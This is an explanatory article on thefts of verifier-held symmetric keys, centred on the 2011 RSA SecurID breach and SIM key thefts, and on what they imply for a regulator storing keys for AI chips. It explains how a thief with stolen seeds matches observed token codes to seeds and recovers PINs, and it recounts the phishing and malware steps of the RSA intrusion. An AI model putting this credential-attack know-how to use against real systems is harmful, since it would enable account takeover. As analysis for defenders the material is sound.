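# Thefts of stored symmetric keys: RSA SecurID seeds, SIM card keys and the risk to a regulator's database of chip secrets

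## Why shared-secret systems keep a copy of every key

A symmetric key, or shared secret, is a secret number that two parties both hold so that one can recognise the other. Many everyday devices prove their identity this way. A SecurID token is a small gadget that shows an employee a login code, which changes every minute or so. The token computes each code from a symmetric key called its seed. A SIM card uses a key called Ki to show a mobile network whose subscription a phone is using. The party that checks the device's answer is called the verifier. The verifier is a login server for the token and the mobile operator for the SIM card.

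The verifier can check the answer only because it holds the same key. Every key therefore exists in at least two places, and the verifier's copy is usually stored in a file with thousands or millions of others. Extracting a key from a well-made device takes slow laboratory work and yields only that key, whereas copying the file yields all of them and lets the thief impersonate any of the devices. Criminals and intelligence agencies have both targeted such files. The problem now matters for AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run large AI models, because a regulator could give each chip a secret key and keep copies in order to check on the chips remotely.

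### Challenge and response

Most of these systems use some form of challenge and response, an exchange in which the device and the verifier both hold the same key, k. Mitchell (1997), in *Authentication using cryptography*, traces the first published examples of the method to a 1978 paper by Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder, and notes that GSM, the European standard for digital mobile phones, uses it.

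1. The verifier picks a random number r and sends it to the device.
2. The device computes t = MAC(k, r) and sends t back.
3. The verifier looks up its own copy of k, computes MAC(k, r) for itself, and accepts the device if the result equals t.

A message authentication code (MAC) is a function that takes a key and a message and returns a short tag. Someone without the key cannot work out the tag for a new message, even after seeing the tags for many old ones.

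Using a new random number r each time changes the device's tag, so an eavesdropper can't record one tag and reuse it later. NIST, the American standards institute, requires in its authentication guidelines that the challenge be at least 64 bits long and practically certain never to repeat during the device's life. SecurID tokens use a clock reading instead of r, which takes one fewer message.

In Mitchell's version, the device computes its tag over r together with the verifier's name. If the protocol omits the name and uses the same key in both directions, an impostor can open a second session, send the verifier's own challenge back to it, and return the verifier's answer as if it came from the device. The impostor can do this without knowing k. Careful message design prevents this attack, but it doesn't help once k has leaked.

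The third step is why the database exists. ISO/IEC (1999), the international standard for this kind of authentication, says that anyone who shares the secret key can check the tag by recalculating it and comparing it with the one received. The verifier can check the tag only by producing it, and any party that can produce it can also impersonate the device.

The verifier cannot protect keys the way a website protects passwords, by storing only a scrambled version. A website can do that because the user sends the password at each login, and the site scrambles it and compares the result with what it stored. A device in a challenge-response exchange never sends its key k, so the verifier receives nothing it could scramble and compare. The designer could store a scrambled value h(k) and have the device answer a challenge r with MAC(h(k), r), but h(k) would then serve as the key, and a thief who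 had it could answer any challenge. Recomputing each key from one master secret when it is needed does not help much either, because a thief could steal the master secret instead.

The ISO/IEC standard attaches two conditions to the method that bear directly on the thefts. Only the device, the verifier and parties that both trust may know the key, and the device and verifier must share it before their first exchange. The standard treats how they come to share it as out of scope, which is reasonable in a document about protocols, but somebody still has to get the keys from the factory to the verifier.

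Another drawback of shared keys is that a tag does not show which of the key's holders computed it. A thief with the verifier's copy may therefore also be able to impersonate the verifier to the device, if the device uses the same key to authenticate the verifier. The verifier also cannot use a tag to prove to anyone else that the device computed it. If a regulator produced a tag in court as evidence that a chip had given a false report, the chip's owner could reply that the regulator was able to compute the tag itself.

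### What a signature changes

A digital signature removes the need for a second copy of the secret. The device holds a private key and the verifier holds the matching public key, which does not reveal the private one. The verifier sends r as before, the device signs it with the private key, and the verifier checks the signature with the public key. The verifier never has to create a signature, and cannot do so without the private key. ISO/IEC (1998), the companion standard for signatures, allows anyone with the public key to do the checking. The device can generate its private key internally, so no copy need ever exist outside it.

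A list of public keys is useless to a thief who can only read the verifier's files, but a thief who can also write to them could add a public key and so enrol a false device. NIST's guidelines likewise require verifiers to protect both public and symmetric keys against modification, but only symmetric keys against disclosure. In systems that generate one-time login codes, NIST states that the devices' symmetric keys are "also present in the verifier". At its highest assurance level, it requires cryptographic login devices to use public-key methods, to protect the secrets if someone compromises the verifier. These rules are about people logging in to computer systems and would not bind a regulator of chips, but the same reasoning applies.

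Systems that use symmetric cryptography usually, but not always, keep a database of secrets worth stealing. Hoepman's *Symmetric key authentication using verification in public* describes smart card protocols that use a symmetric cipher but in which the verifier's key cannot generate a valid response. Neither SecurID tokens nor SIM cards work like that.

Signatures are much better on this point, but a article by the security company Sophos says the designers of SIM cards did not use them mainly because of performance. Public-key methods need arithmetic on very large numbers, and the processors in SIM cards and many phones were too weak to do it comfortably. When a reader objected that plenty of cards can now manage, the article's author replied that the constraint was real, or seemed real, when the standards were fixed. An AI chip has computing power to spare, so the case for using shared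 secrets there has to rest on something other than performance.

### The quantum motive

A regulator might want a chip to prove its identity and show that it is still in the country its exporter was licensed to send it to. It might also want an attestation, which is a cryptographic report by the chip on its own state, to show that the chip runs approved firmware.

Either proof could use signatures or MACs. The argument for MACs is that a large quantum computer would break the signatures in common use today. These rest on one of two problems, factoring large numbers (the RSA method) or computing discrete logarithms on elliptic curves, and a quantum procedure known as Shor's algorithm solves both efficiently. Its user could calculate a device's private key from its public key. The verifier's list of public keys, harmless until then, would become as good as a list of private ones. (The RSA method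 and the company RSA, which made the SecurID token, take their name from the same three inventors. The theft from the company did not break the method.)

Nobody has yet built a quantum computer large enough to break RSA or elliptic-curve keys, but estimates of the size needed have fallen a lot. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) cites one estimate that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take about 20 million physical qubits (the hardware units of a quantum computer) and eight hours. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gives a figure of 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days, but it uses a special type of qubit, so the difference between the two figures does not measure progress on the same hardware. For 256-bit elliptic curves, the *Brief introduction* cites an estimate of under half a million superconducting qubits and a running time of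 minutes. Some proposed designs need fewer than 100,000 qubits, but *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers the half-million-qubit machine better understood and probably easier to build.

Symmetric keys resist quantum attack far better. An attacker who has recorded one challenge and its tag can test candidate keys offline by computing the tag under each one and comparing it with the recorded tag. For a key of n bits, an ordinary computer needs on the order of 2^n trials, while the best general quantum attack, Grover's algorithm, needs about the square root of that, 2^(n/2). Encryption Consulting credits AES-256, the 256-bit version of the most widely used symmetric cipher, with roughly 128 bits of security against a quantum computer, which is ample.

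The same arithmetic leaves a 128-bit key with 64 bits of security. SecurID seeds are 128 bits long, according to *The March 2011 RSA Hack*, a student presentation on the theft. Such a key would still be hard to break, because Grover's steps have to run one after another, and at a million steps a second, 2^64 of them would take about half a million years. Dividing the work among a million quantum computers would make it only a thousand times faster. *Impact of Quantum Computing on Symmetric Cryptography* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, discusses these practical obstacles at length, including error correction. A designer of a new system can avoid the problem by choosing 256-bit keys.

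The draft timetable from NIST (2024) for retiring algorithms that a quantum computer could break reflects this difference. It covers signatures and the public-key methods for agreeing on keys, but not AES-256. Weak symmetric standards are also being retired, though not because of quantum computers. Those at the 112-bit level lose their approval from 2030, according to PQShield's *NIST recommends timelines for transitioning cryptographic algorithms*.

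For someone designing a chip now, the quantum threat matters mainly if the chip will stay in use for a long time with keys that nobody can change. An adversary can record encrypted messages today and could decrypt them years later, but to forge a proof of identity, the attacker needs a quantum computer while the verifier still accepts answers from the chip. A chip retired before such a machine exists is therefore not at risk of this kind of forgery. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Urge Post-Quantum Shift as AI Advances Affect Cryptography* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised operators of national security systems to deal early with hardware roots of trust, the built-in components on which a device's other security checks depend, because these may be impossible to alter once equipment is in service. The federal deadline for abandoning the vulnerable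 methods has also moved from 2035 to 2030 according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, or to 2031 according to Coker (2026), in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*.

The threat from quantum computers is a sound reason not to build today's common signatures into long-lived chips. It is a weaker reason to prefer shared secrets, because signatures designed to resist quantum computers also exist. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the AI-found results that unsettled cryptographers in late 2026 do not break these signatures. Shared secrets use older and simpler mathematics, but they require a database of keys that can be stolen without a quantum computer.

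### Where the copies leak

A shared key passes through several parties before a verifier can use it, and each may have a copy worth stealing. The first is the maker. A SIM card factory writes a randomly generated key, called Ki, into the card's protected storage, from which nobody is supposed to be able to read it back. Sophos points out that somebody must then keep a copy until an operator buys the card. Such an archive can cover many customers' devices, and it is dangerous for as long as the maker keeps it. In March 2011 intruders broke into RSA and took information about SecurID that very likely included the company's copies of token seeds.

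The copies then have to reach the verifier as files, either on a disk or over a network. If the files are poorly encrypted or not encrypted at all, a thief can steal the keys in transit without breaking into the maker's archive or the verifier's database. The news site The Intercept reported in February 2015 that the British and American signals intelligence agencies, GCHQ and the NSA, had collected SIM keys in bulk around 2010 by intercepting files sent from card makers to mobile operators. Many accounts, including Sophos's, describe this as a break-in at a card manufacturer, which is a separate claim.

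The last copy is in the verifier's live database. A maker can delete its archive after delivery or keep it offline, and a sender can encrypt files in transit, but the verifier needs the keys every time it authenticates a device, so some working system must always be able to reach them. In April 2025 SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, disclosed that intruders had copied SIM keys from its own subscriber servers, which store customers' identities and keys.

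## How a SecurID token computes its codes and what a seed thief still needs

A SecurID token has no connection to the login server, so it can't receive a random challenge and uses the time instead. *The RSA SecurID Problem* (2011) describes the hardware as a display, a clock, a secret key and a keyed hash function (which does the job of the MAC in a challenge-response exchange), all in a tamper-resistant case.

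### From seed to six digits

RSA writes a random 128-bit seed into each token at the factory, and the seed stays the same for the token's life. Tokens introduced since 2003 compute their codes with the AES cipher. McLellan (2004), in *RE: securid AES tokens*, a mailing-list post by a consultant to RSA, lists the inputs besides the seed: 64 bits for the time, 32 bits for the token's serial number and 32 bits of padding. The remaining details are in python-securid's *Source code for securid.token*, part of an open-source program that generates the same codes.

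1. The token takes the date and time and rounds the minute down to a multiple of four, so that 14:37 becomes 14:36.
2. It fills a 16-byte block with the year, eight digits of the serial number and fixed padding, and encrypts the block with AES, using the seed as the key.
3. It uses the result as the key for encrypting a second block, which contains the year and the month. It repeats this with the day added, then the hour, then the minute, which makes five encryptions in all.
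4. The last result is 16 bytes long and contains four codes of four bytes each, one for every minute from 14:36 to 14:39. At 14:37 the token picks the second group, reads it as a number and displays the last six digits. If the number is 3,018,794,573, the token code is 794573.

The first four results stay the same for an hour, so the token needs only one new encryption every four minutes.

The serial number is not secret. McLellan explains that it is there to stop an attacker from computing one library of codes for all possible seeds and using it against every token. It does not protect against someone who has stolen the seeds together with their serial numbers. Such a thief doesn't need a token either. Debian's manual page *stoken(1)* describes a free program that imports a SecurID seed and displays the current code on an ordinary computer.

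### The older hash and its weaknesses

Before 2003, SecurID tokens used a secret function that John Brainard had designed in 1985, with a seed of only 64 bits. The chip was a 4-bit processor running at less than one megahertz. In *Initial Cryptanalysis of the RSA SecurID Algorithm*, Mudge and Kingpin (2001) thought the design was a responsible choice for such limited hardware. In December 2000, somebody posted a reverse-engineered version of the function on the internet, and Mudge and Kingpin confirmed that it was accurate by comparing it with their own earlier reverse engineering.

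They also found that the function distinguished only 4,194,304 different times, enough for about 16 years of codes, which is longer than a token lasts. But anyone who learned the seed could run a software copy of the token at high speed and, within minutes, print every code it would ever display. They described this as equivalent to cloning the token.

Biryukov, Lano and Preneel (2003) showed how to find a seed by watching the codes in *Cryptanalysis of the Alleged SecurID Hash Function*. The old function expands the time to 64 bits, shuffles the bits in an order that depends on the seed, and mixes them in four rounds of 64 small steps, each using one bit of the key. It then shuffles the bits again and converts the result to decimal digits. The mixing steps are not reversible, so two different times can lead to the same intermediate value. The rest of the calculation is then identical, and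 the token shows the same codes at both times. Whether two times collide depends on the seed, so a collision gives information about it.

An attacker who could feed chosen inputs to the four mixing rounds would need about 70 of them, and a PC would then find the key in a few milliseconds. A real token takes only the time as input, so the attacker has to record its display and wait. Biryukov and colleagues suggest pointing a camera at the token and reading the digits with character-recognition software. About 10% of tokens show at least one usable collision within two months, and 35% do within a year. Recovering the seed from a collision takes about 2^48 SecurID calculations, about 65,000 times fewer than trying all 2^64 seeds.

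This weakness was serious but hard to exploit, since an attacker had to watch one token for months to recover one seed. Biryukov and colleagues recommended a publicly reviewed algorithm with a 128-bit key and named AES as a good candidate. RSA had begun introducing AES tokens that February. A reader commenting on Schneier (2011), *RSA Security, Inc Hacked*, wrote that RSA sold tokens with a life of at most five years, so few if any of the old type can have been in use when the company lost its data in 2011.

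RSA had always maintained that SecurID's security did not depend on keeping the function secret. By 2011 the function was public, because RSA distributed software versions of the token that anyone could take apart. The shortcut through the old hash no longer worked, so an attacker needed to steal the seeds.

### What the server checks

At login the user types a user name, a PIN and the token code. The server looks up which token belongs to that user name, finds that token's seed, and computes the code itself.

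The two clocks never agree perfectly, so the server records how far each token's clock has drifted and accepts codes from a little before and after the expected minute. According to RSA's *Explanation of Next Tokencode Mode and Small, Medium and Large authentication windows*, the file that carries a token's seed also sets the size of these windows, with 60, 120 and 600 seconds as example values. According to a separate RSA support note, if a code falls outside the range for automatic acceptance but inside a wider one, the server also asks for the next code. One range in that note covers 1,441 codes, or 12 hours in either direction at one code a minute. A stranger might guess one code in such a range by luck, but is very unlikely to guess the next one too.

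The server also accepts each code only once. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *RSA Token Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* tells staff that a code becomes invalid once used, and that an unused code expires shortly after the display changes. Someone who steals a single code therefore has to use it before its owner does, and within a minute or so.

The PIN protects against theft of the token itself. At Livermore, users type it before the token code, so a PIN of a3baa3ba and a code of 794573 make the passcode a3baa3ba794573. The python-securid program also supports adding the PIN to the code digit by digit, without carrying. With a PIN of 1234, the code 794573 becomes 795707. An eavesdropper who sees only 795707 cannot separate the two numbers, but an eavesdropper who also has the seed can compute 794573 and subtract it to recover the PIN.

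RSA's inventors Brainard, Kaliski and Rivest (2003) warn in *Method and apparatus for performing enhanced time-based authentication*, a patent application, that with simple combinations like this, an attacker who sees the results of several PIN entries within one time interval may be able to work out the PIN. Some installations had no PIN at all, according to *RSA compromise*, a 2011 analysis by the security company SecureWorks, which Sophos later bought.

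### How seed records reached customers, and why RSA kept copies

Each customer ran its own login server and needed the seeds of the tokens it had bought, so RSA sent them in a file with each batch. McLellan says RSA digitally signed these files and the login servers would register only seeds with a valid RSA signature. The signature stopped customers from enrolling tokens that RSA had not made, but keeping the seeds secret depended on encryption and careful handling. Readers of Schneier's blog recalled encrypted seed files, and CDs (earlier, floppy disks) in sealed envelopes.

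After delivery, RSA had no technical need for the seeds, because the customer's server did all the checking. *The RSA SecurID Problem* considers whether the company might have calculated each seed from a master secret and the token's serial number. A thief would then have needed only the master secret. McLellan's description of the seeds as truly random suggests that RSA did not do this. Even so, the factory had to record which seed went into which token.

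RSA did not explain publicly why it kept the records. The most likely reason is customer support. If a customer lost its seed database, none of its staff could log in, and without a backup it would have to buy new tokens for everyone. A reader of Schneier (2011), *Details of the RSA Hack*, observed that vendors of symmetric-key systems often keep backups for this reason, especially where nobody can change the keys in the devices and customers are careless with their own copies. The blog Good Enough Security raises the possibility that nobody at RSA bothered to delete the records.

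RSA would not have needed to keep the seeds to avoid giving two tokens the same one, though another of Schneier's readers said this was why it kept them. With random 128-bit seeds, the chance of any duplicate among 40 million tokens is about 2 in 10^24. RSA could also have checked for duplicates by storing hashes of the seeds, as a further reader replied.

RSA could have kept its backups encrypted and offline, at the price of a slower response when a customer called for help.

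### What the thief still lacks

A thief with a stolen seed record has a token's serial number and seed, and can therefore compute every code that token will display. The record does not identify the token's user. The customer's administrator enters that information on the customer's own server when assigning the token to an employee. Securology (2011), a security blog, estimated that a thief with RSA's records had half of what was needed, and that the other half, the token assignments and PINs, was on the customer's premises. The thief also needs a user name, which is often easy to guess from an e-mail address.

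A thief can get all of this by observing a single login. A phishing page that imitates the company's login screen, or a keylogger that records what the user types, collects the user name, the PIN and the current token code. If the seeds are still secret, the code is almost useless to the thief because it expires within a minute or so. But a thief who has the seeds can use the code long afterwards to identify the victim's token. The thief computes the code that each stolen seed would have produced at the minute of the login and keeps the seeds that match.

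One of Schneier's readers described how this could become routine. Criminals already sold logs from infected computers, which included user names, passwords and old one-time codes with the exact time of entry. Someone with the seed database could buy these logs and automatically match them with the seeds.

### Matching a code to a seed

Suppose the thief has 40 million seeds, roughly the number of tokens that Good Enough Security gives. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so when the thief observes one code from the victim's token, about 40 wrong seeds will match it by chance. Each of these has a one-in-a-million chance of also matching a second code from a different login. The expected number of wrong seeds left is then 0.00004, so the thief has almost certainly identified the token.

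In general, for N seeds, m observed codes and a window of w codes that might be correct at each login, the expected number of wrong seeds left is

N × (w / 1,000,000)^m.

The window matters because the thief, like the server, does not know exactly how far the token's clock has drifted. If it could be a minute fast or slow, three codes are possible at each login, so w = 3. The expected number of wrong seeds that match rises to 120 after one code and 0.00036 after two, or about one chance in 2,800 of a false match. A clock that is a minute fast on Monday will almost certainly still be a minute fast on Tuesday, so the thief can require the same drift at both logins, which reduces the chance of a false match to about one in 8,300.

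The thief needs even less if the stolen records show which customer bought which tokens. The table compares a search of all 40 million seeds with a search of the 10,000 belonging to one large company.

| Seeds searched | Codes possible at each login | Wrong seeds left after one code | Wrong seeds left after two codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 1 | 40 | 0.00004 |
| 40 million | 3 | 120 | 0.00036 |
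| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.00000001 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.00000009 |

For the single company, one observed code is enough about 97 times in 100, even with the wider window. The exact number of stolen seeds hardly matters. Dark Reading's *RSA Breach Leaves Customers Bracing For Worst* put the number of tokens shipped at 25 million, which would leave 25 wrong seeds after one code instead of 40. A desktop computer can test 40 million seeds, which takes 200 million AES encryptions, in minutes at most.

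A PIN that the user types in front of the code does not hinder the search for the seed, since the thief can read it off. A four-digit PIN added numerically to the code makes the search slightly longer. The PIN then affects all but the first two digits of the observed number, so one login leaves about 400,000 wrong seeds, each paired with the PIN that would explain the number. A second login leaves 0.4 wrong seeds on average, and a third identifies both the correct seed and the PIN. SecureWorks also concluded, without giving a calculation, that a small number of observed codes may identify the seed and that PINs can leak in the same way.

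An attacker without seeds must guess. Each guess at a token code has a one in a million chance of being right, or three in a million if the server accepts three codes, and an unknown four-digit PIN makes success 10,000 times less likely. After repeated failures (three by default, according to RSA's support note), RSA's server also requires the next code even when the attacker enters a correct one. The attacker would then have to guess correctly twice in a row, whereas someone with the right seed can compute the next code.

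Without an observed code, the seeds are little help to a thief. With 40 million seeds, every six-digit number is the current code of about 40 tokens, so the list doesn't narrow down which number to try. Knowing which seeds belong to a company with 10,000 tokens raises the chance of each guess to one in 10,000, still too low to get past a server that limits failed attempts. One of Schneier's readers calculated that a thief with 100,000 seeds could try every combination of seed and four-digit PIN over a weekend, at nearly 5,800 attempts a second. Another replied that no login server should accept anywhere near that many.

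### RSA's claim about a "direct attack"

RSA's *Required Actions for SecurID Installations*, its March 2011 notice to customers, said the company was confident that the stolen information did not enable a "successful direct attack" on any SecurID customer. It conceded that the information might make a customer's login system less effective "as part of a broader attack". It did not identify the information. In a later statement, quoted in Securosis' *RSA Releases (Almost) More Information*, RSA said an attacker would need several pieces of information about the token, the customer, the users and their PINs, and that RSA never held some of these.

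Securosis, a security research firm, concluded that the thieves must have taken token records or something similar. *The RSA SecurID Problem*, written when less was known, suggested that a key database had probably not been stolen, because a company as sophisticated as RSA would not have mishandled such an obvious danger. It focused more on possible flaws in the software that customers used to manage their tokens.

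Even if the thieves took the seeds, RSA's statement is correct for most customers if "direct attack" is read narrowly, as an attack that uses only the stolen data. The word "any" is harder to defend. If a firm had 50 tokens and no PINs, and the stolen records showed which 50 seeds it had, a thief who correctly guessed an employee's user name and picked one of the seeds would have a 1 in 50 chance of logging in at the first attempt. RSA may not have had such records for every customer, because it sold many tokens through resellers and did not always know the final buyer.

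The statement was misleading about the danger. Companies buy tokens so that a stolen user name and PIN will not be enough to log in. A thief who has the seeds can log in with a stolen user name and PIN after seeing a code or two from the token. The same phishing page or keylogger collects all three, so the "broader attack" could be ordinary phishing or keylogging.

The advice in RSA's notice fits this reading better than its reassurance does. RSA told customers to enforce strong PINs, to warn staff against suspicious e-mails and against giving out user names, and to check whether their help desks were leaking information. These measures protect the information a seed thief would still need, but they cannot make the token's codes secret again. That takes a new token, because nobody can load a new seed into a SecurID token already in use.

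## The 2011 break-in at RSA and the attacks on defence contractors

In 2011 RSA was a division of EMC, an American maker of data storage systems. RSA had more than 70% of the market for two-factor login products, according to figures from the research firm IDC published in Dark Reading, and its customers included banks, government agencies and weapons manufacturers. The people who broke into RSA that March began by emailing a few ordinary employees.

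### From a recruitment email to the SecurID data

RSA described the start of the attack in a blog post in early April 2011, and Breaking Defense's *China Attacked Internet Security Company RSA* (2012) quotes the main passage. Over two days, the attacker sent two different emails with the subject line "2011 Recruitment Plan" to two small groups of employees, none of whom RSA considered high-profile targets. The emails landed in the junk folder, but one employee retrieved a copy and opened the attached spreadsheet.

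For months, nobody outside the investigation seemed to have the email. Timo Hirvonen, an analyst at the security company F-Secure, found it in August. Somebody, probably an employee, had uploaded it on 19 March to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files and shares them with security companies, and it had gone unnoticed among tens of millions of samples. The email was dated 3 March. The sender had made it look like a message from the recruitment site Beyond.com, and its only line of text asked the reader to open and view the file. It went to one EMC employee, with copies to three others. This matches an account from June, when, as *RSA Executive Reveals More SecurID Breach Details* (Rashid, 2011) reports, the RSA executive Uri Rivner told a conference panel that only four employees had received the emails.

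The spreadsheet contained a hidden Adobe Flash animation, which Excel ran automatically. The animation exploited a flaw in Flash to install Poison Ivy, a common tool for controlling someone else's computer, and then closed Excel. The intruder could then use the employee's machine and open any network drive the employee could.

The flaw was a zero-day, meaning that Adobe had not yet released a fix. Adobe announced the flaw on 14 March and fixed it on 21 March, four days after RSA disclosed the theft. F-Secure therefore concluded that RSA could not have protected itself by keeping its software up to date. However, RSA could have disabled embedded objects in spreadsheets. One of Schneier's readers wrote that their employer had done so across the company because of this kind of risk.

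After breaking into an ordinary employee's computer, the intruders still had to reach the system they wanted. Coviello, RSA's executive chairman, explained how they did this to a group of analysts on 1 April, and one of them, Avivah Litan of the research firm Gartner, published a summary. According to eWeek's *RSA's SecurID Breach Started with Phishing Email* (2011), Litan wrote that the intruders collected login details and used one account to reach another, including accounts in the IT department, until they had privileged access to their target. Privileged access means having an administrator's powers, such as reading other people's files or changing who may log in where.

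Tom Heiser, RSA's president, said in October that the intruders also had inside information about how the company named its computers and about its Active Directory, the Microsoft system that lists a network's users and machines. According to eWeek's *RSA Blames SecurID Breach on Two Attacker Groups, Unnamed Country* (2011), Heiser thought this had helped them disguise their activity as normal traffic. Another analyst on the April call, Jon Oltsik, guessed that they had spent several months in the network. If they first got in through the email of 3 March, they had at most two weeks before RSA's announcement, and any longer preparation would have taken place outside the network. Otherwise, they had some earlier access that RSA never described.

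The intruders packed the stolen data into password-protected archives and sent them by FTP, an old file transfer method, to a server they had compromised at a hosting company. Virus Bulletin's *RSA gives insight into anatomy of attack on its systems* (2011) adds that they then collected the archives and deleted them from that server to remove the traces. Some of Schneier's readers were astonished that RSA's network allowed the FTP transfer. One said that staff at their workplace could send files by FTP only to servers the company had approved in advance, after a fairly long process.

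RSA itself detected the attack while it was under way, using a network-monitoring product called NetWitness. By contrast, outsiders had alerted the victim in 86% of breaches in a study by the telecommunications company Verizon, which Coviello (2011) cited in *Written Testimony* to the House intelligence committee on 4 October. But by Litan's account, the intruders were already moving files to the outside server when RSA noticed them. Litan argued that the monitoring system's warnings had evidently been too weak to make anyone shut the attack down at once. Litan added that RSA sold software that spots abnormal behaviour in bank customers' accounts but had not applied the same techniques to its own systems.

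### The disclosure on 17 March

RSA announced the theft on 17 March, two weeks after the email. EMC's (2011) stock-market filing included an open letter from Coviello and the customer notice containing RSA's assurance about a "direct attack". Coviello described the intrusion as an advanced persistent threat, the industry's term for a patient, well-resourced attacker, usually working for a state. He wrote that the attackers had extracted "certain information", some of it specifically related to SecurID. RSA had no evidence that its other products were similarly affected, and did not believe the attackers had obtained personal data about customers or staff. EMC expected no material effect on its finances.

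The notice urged "immediate action" and made nine general recommendations, on matters such as social media use, administrators' privileges and software updates. It did not recommend replacing the tokens. Almost all of the advice would have been sensible for any company at any time, so customers could not work out from it what the thieves had taken.

RSA did tell some customers more. Krebs (2011), a computer crime journalist, reported on 30 March that the company had briefed a small group of customers and industry leaders after they signed non-disclosure agreements. Two of Schneier's readers later wrote that RSA had been privately giving details to affected organisations, including one reader's medium-sized firm. A third reader objected that anyone could claim anything about a private briefing, and asked why RSA did not give the same information to independent experts.

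### What the thieves took

RSA publicly confirmed only that the thieves took information related to SecurID and, in June, that somebody had used it in an attack. It did not say that the thieves took seeds. Carr (2011), in *Breach of Trust*, points to RSA's list of questions and answers for customers, which included "Have my SecurID token records been taken?" RSA replied, without saying yes or no, that an attacker would also need information held only by the customer.

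Carr concluded from this that the thieves took everything RSA had on SecurID. But RSA had said that the thieves lacked what only customers held, which does not mean that they had all the rest. Carr also suspected that they had taken data on RSA's other products, because Coviello had written that only some of the information "extracted from RSA's systems" related to SecurID. However, "systems" here most naturally means the company's computers, and the other information could have been anything stored on them.

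The main evidence that the thieves took seeds is that RSA offered most of its business customers new tokens in June. A new SecurID token computes its codes in the same way as an old one, and the only important difference is its seed. New tokens would not have helped if the thieves had stolen a description of the algorithm or the source code of the login server. RSA also told customers in June that the attack on Lockheed Martin did not reflect any new vulnerability in SecurID technology. This makes it less likely that the thieves had found and used a design flaw, and leaves stolen seeds as the obvious explanation.

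RSA, however, said the offer was meant to reinforce customers' trust. A company might well replace sound products for that reason, so the offer alone proves little. Together with the confirmed use of the data against Lockheed Martin, it makes the theft of seeds very likely. Sophos' *Recent Events Cause Re-assessment of SecurID Integrity* (2011) also described growing evidence that the seeds were no longer secret, but noted that RSA had not directly confirmed this.

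Other evidence on this point is poor. The most specific statement available comes from an anonymous source at Lockheed Martin, quoted in slides from a Boston University course, who said that the attackers "apparently" had the seeds, the serial numbers and the algorithm. General Keith Alexander, head of the US military's Cyber Command, had the best access to secret information of anyone who spoke publicly, but was loose about the details. In his written statement to the Senate, *Statement of General Keith B. Alexander* (2012), he said that the intruders had compromised the tokens' algorithm, and a few lines later he referred to "stolen certificates". SecurID tokens do not use certificates to compute their codes, and their algorithm had been public for years.

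### Whether customers knew enough

Customers complained that they could not judge their own risk, because RSA did not publicly tell them whether their seeds had been stolen. A company whose seeds had been stolen needed to replace its tokens, or suspend remote logins until it could, while any other company could have kept its tokens and followed RSA's general advice. Sophos also pointed out that nobody could verify RSA's assurances about its remedies without a detailed description of what the thieves had taken.

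Bobby Kuzma ran a technology company in Florida and had SecurID users among his clients. He told eWeek that RSA "clearly knew what was breached" and should have replaced the tokens immediately instead of waiting for attacks on defence contractors (*RSA Will Replace SecurID Tokens in Response to Lockheed Martin Attack*, 2011).

Virus Bulletin, which reports on malware, praised RSA in April for being open about the attack and thought that others could learn from its account. RSA had published more about how the intruders got in than many victims do. But customers needed to know what the intruders took to decide what to do about their tokens, and Virus Bulletin acknowledged that many SecurID users might still wonder whether they were secure.

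Heiser later said RSA had kept silent because it did not want to show the attackers how much of their activity it had uncovered. That is a good reason to withhold forensic clues, such as the names of servers that investigators were watching, but a poor one to withhold the nature of the stolen data, because the thieves already knew what they had copied. RSA might have worried that other criminals would try to buy the data once they knew it was worth buying, but Heiser did not mention this.

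RSA thought it worthwhile to replace the tokens of its most exposed customers before it offered replacements more generally. In his letter of 6 June, printed in full in Finextra's *RSA offers to replace all SecurID tokens following corporate hack attacks* (2011), Coviello wrote that certain features of the break-in had pointed to an attacker looking for defence secrets. RSA had therefore been working with government agencies and defence companies to replace their tokens on an accelerated timetable, which it called a precaution. Most other customers had only the general advice until June.

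### Lockheed Martin

On Saturday 21 May 2011, just over nine weeks after RSA's announcement, Lockheed Martin detected an attack on its network. The company makes fighter aircraft and missiles and is one of the US government's largest suppliers. Lockheed Martin (2011) made the attack public a week later and called it "significant and tenacious". It said its security staff had noticed the attack almost immediately and were still working to restore employees' access to the network, and that no customer, program or employee personal data had been compromised. A Defense Department spokeswoman told the Associated Press (2011) that the effect on the Pentagon was minimal. Neither the company nor the government gave technical details.

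RSA established the connection on 2 June. In the letter four days later, Coviello told customers that information stolen in March had been "an element of an attempted broader attack" on Lockheed Martin. This is the strongest evidence that anyone used the stolen data, because RSA had a strong commercial reason to deny it. Sophos also noted press reports in which sources at Lockheed Martin called the RSA breach "a direct contributing factor". RSA had also used the phrase "broader attack" in March, and it is consistent with a thief who had the seeds and obtained user names and PINs in some other way. Neither company explained how the attackers did this.

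Coviello wrote that Lockheed Martin had thwarted the attack, while eWeek reported that the intruders got past SecurID and into the network but compromised no information. Both accounts can be correct. An intruder with a valid user name, PIN and token code looks like an employee at the login screen, so Lockheed Martin's staff may have caught the intruders only after they had logged in and done something suspicious. In its own statement, the company discussed its data but did not say whether anyone had logged in.

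### L-3, Northrop Grumman and other possible victims

Reports soon linked two more defence contractors to the theft, and the case of L-3 Communications is the better supported. Carr mentions an internal company email that reportedly said attackers had used duplicate SecurID tokens, and eWeek wrote in June that L-3 executives had spoken of cloned tokens. Anyone with the stolen seeds could easily make such clones, but these reports do not say how L-3 knew, or whether the attackers got in. RSA told eWeek that it was still investigating. By October it counted only one case in which the stolen data had played a part, so it had presumably not confirmed the one at L-3.

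The evidence about Northrop Grumman is weaker. The company suspended all remote access to its network around the beginning of June, which Finextra reported alongside rumours of attacks on other weapons manufacturers. Northrop Grumman may have been attacked, or it may have been taking precautions after the news about Lockheed Martin. Krebs, in *Who Else Was Hit by the RSA Attackers?*, later listed it among dozens of organisations connected with the same attackers, including Google, IBM and the US tax service. Krebs warned that some of them, including several antivirus firms, might be listed because they had deliberately infected their own machines to study the malware. Even a real infection would not show that anyone had used a SecurID seed.

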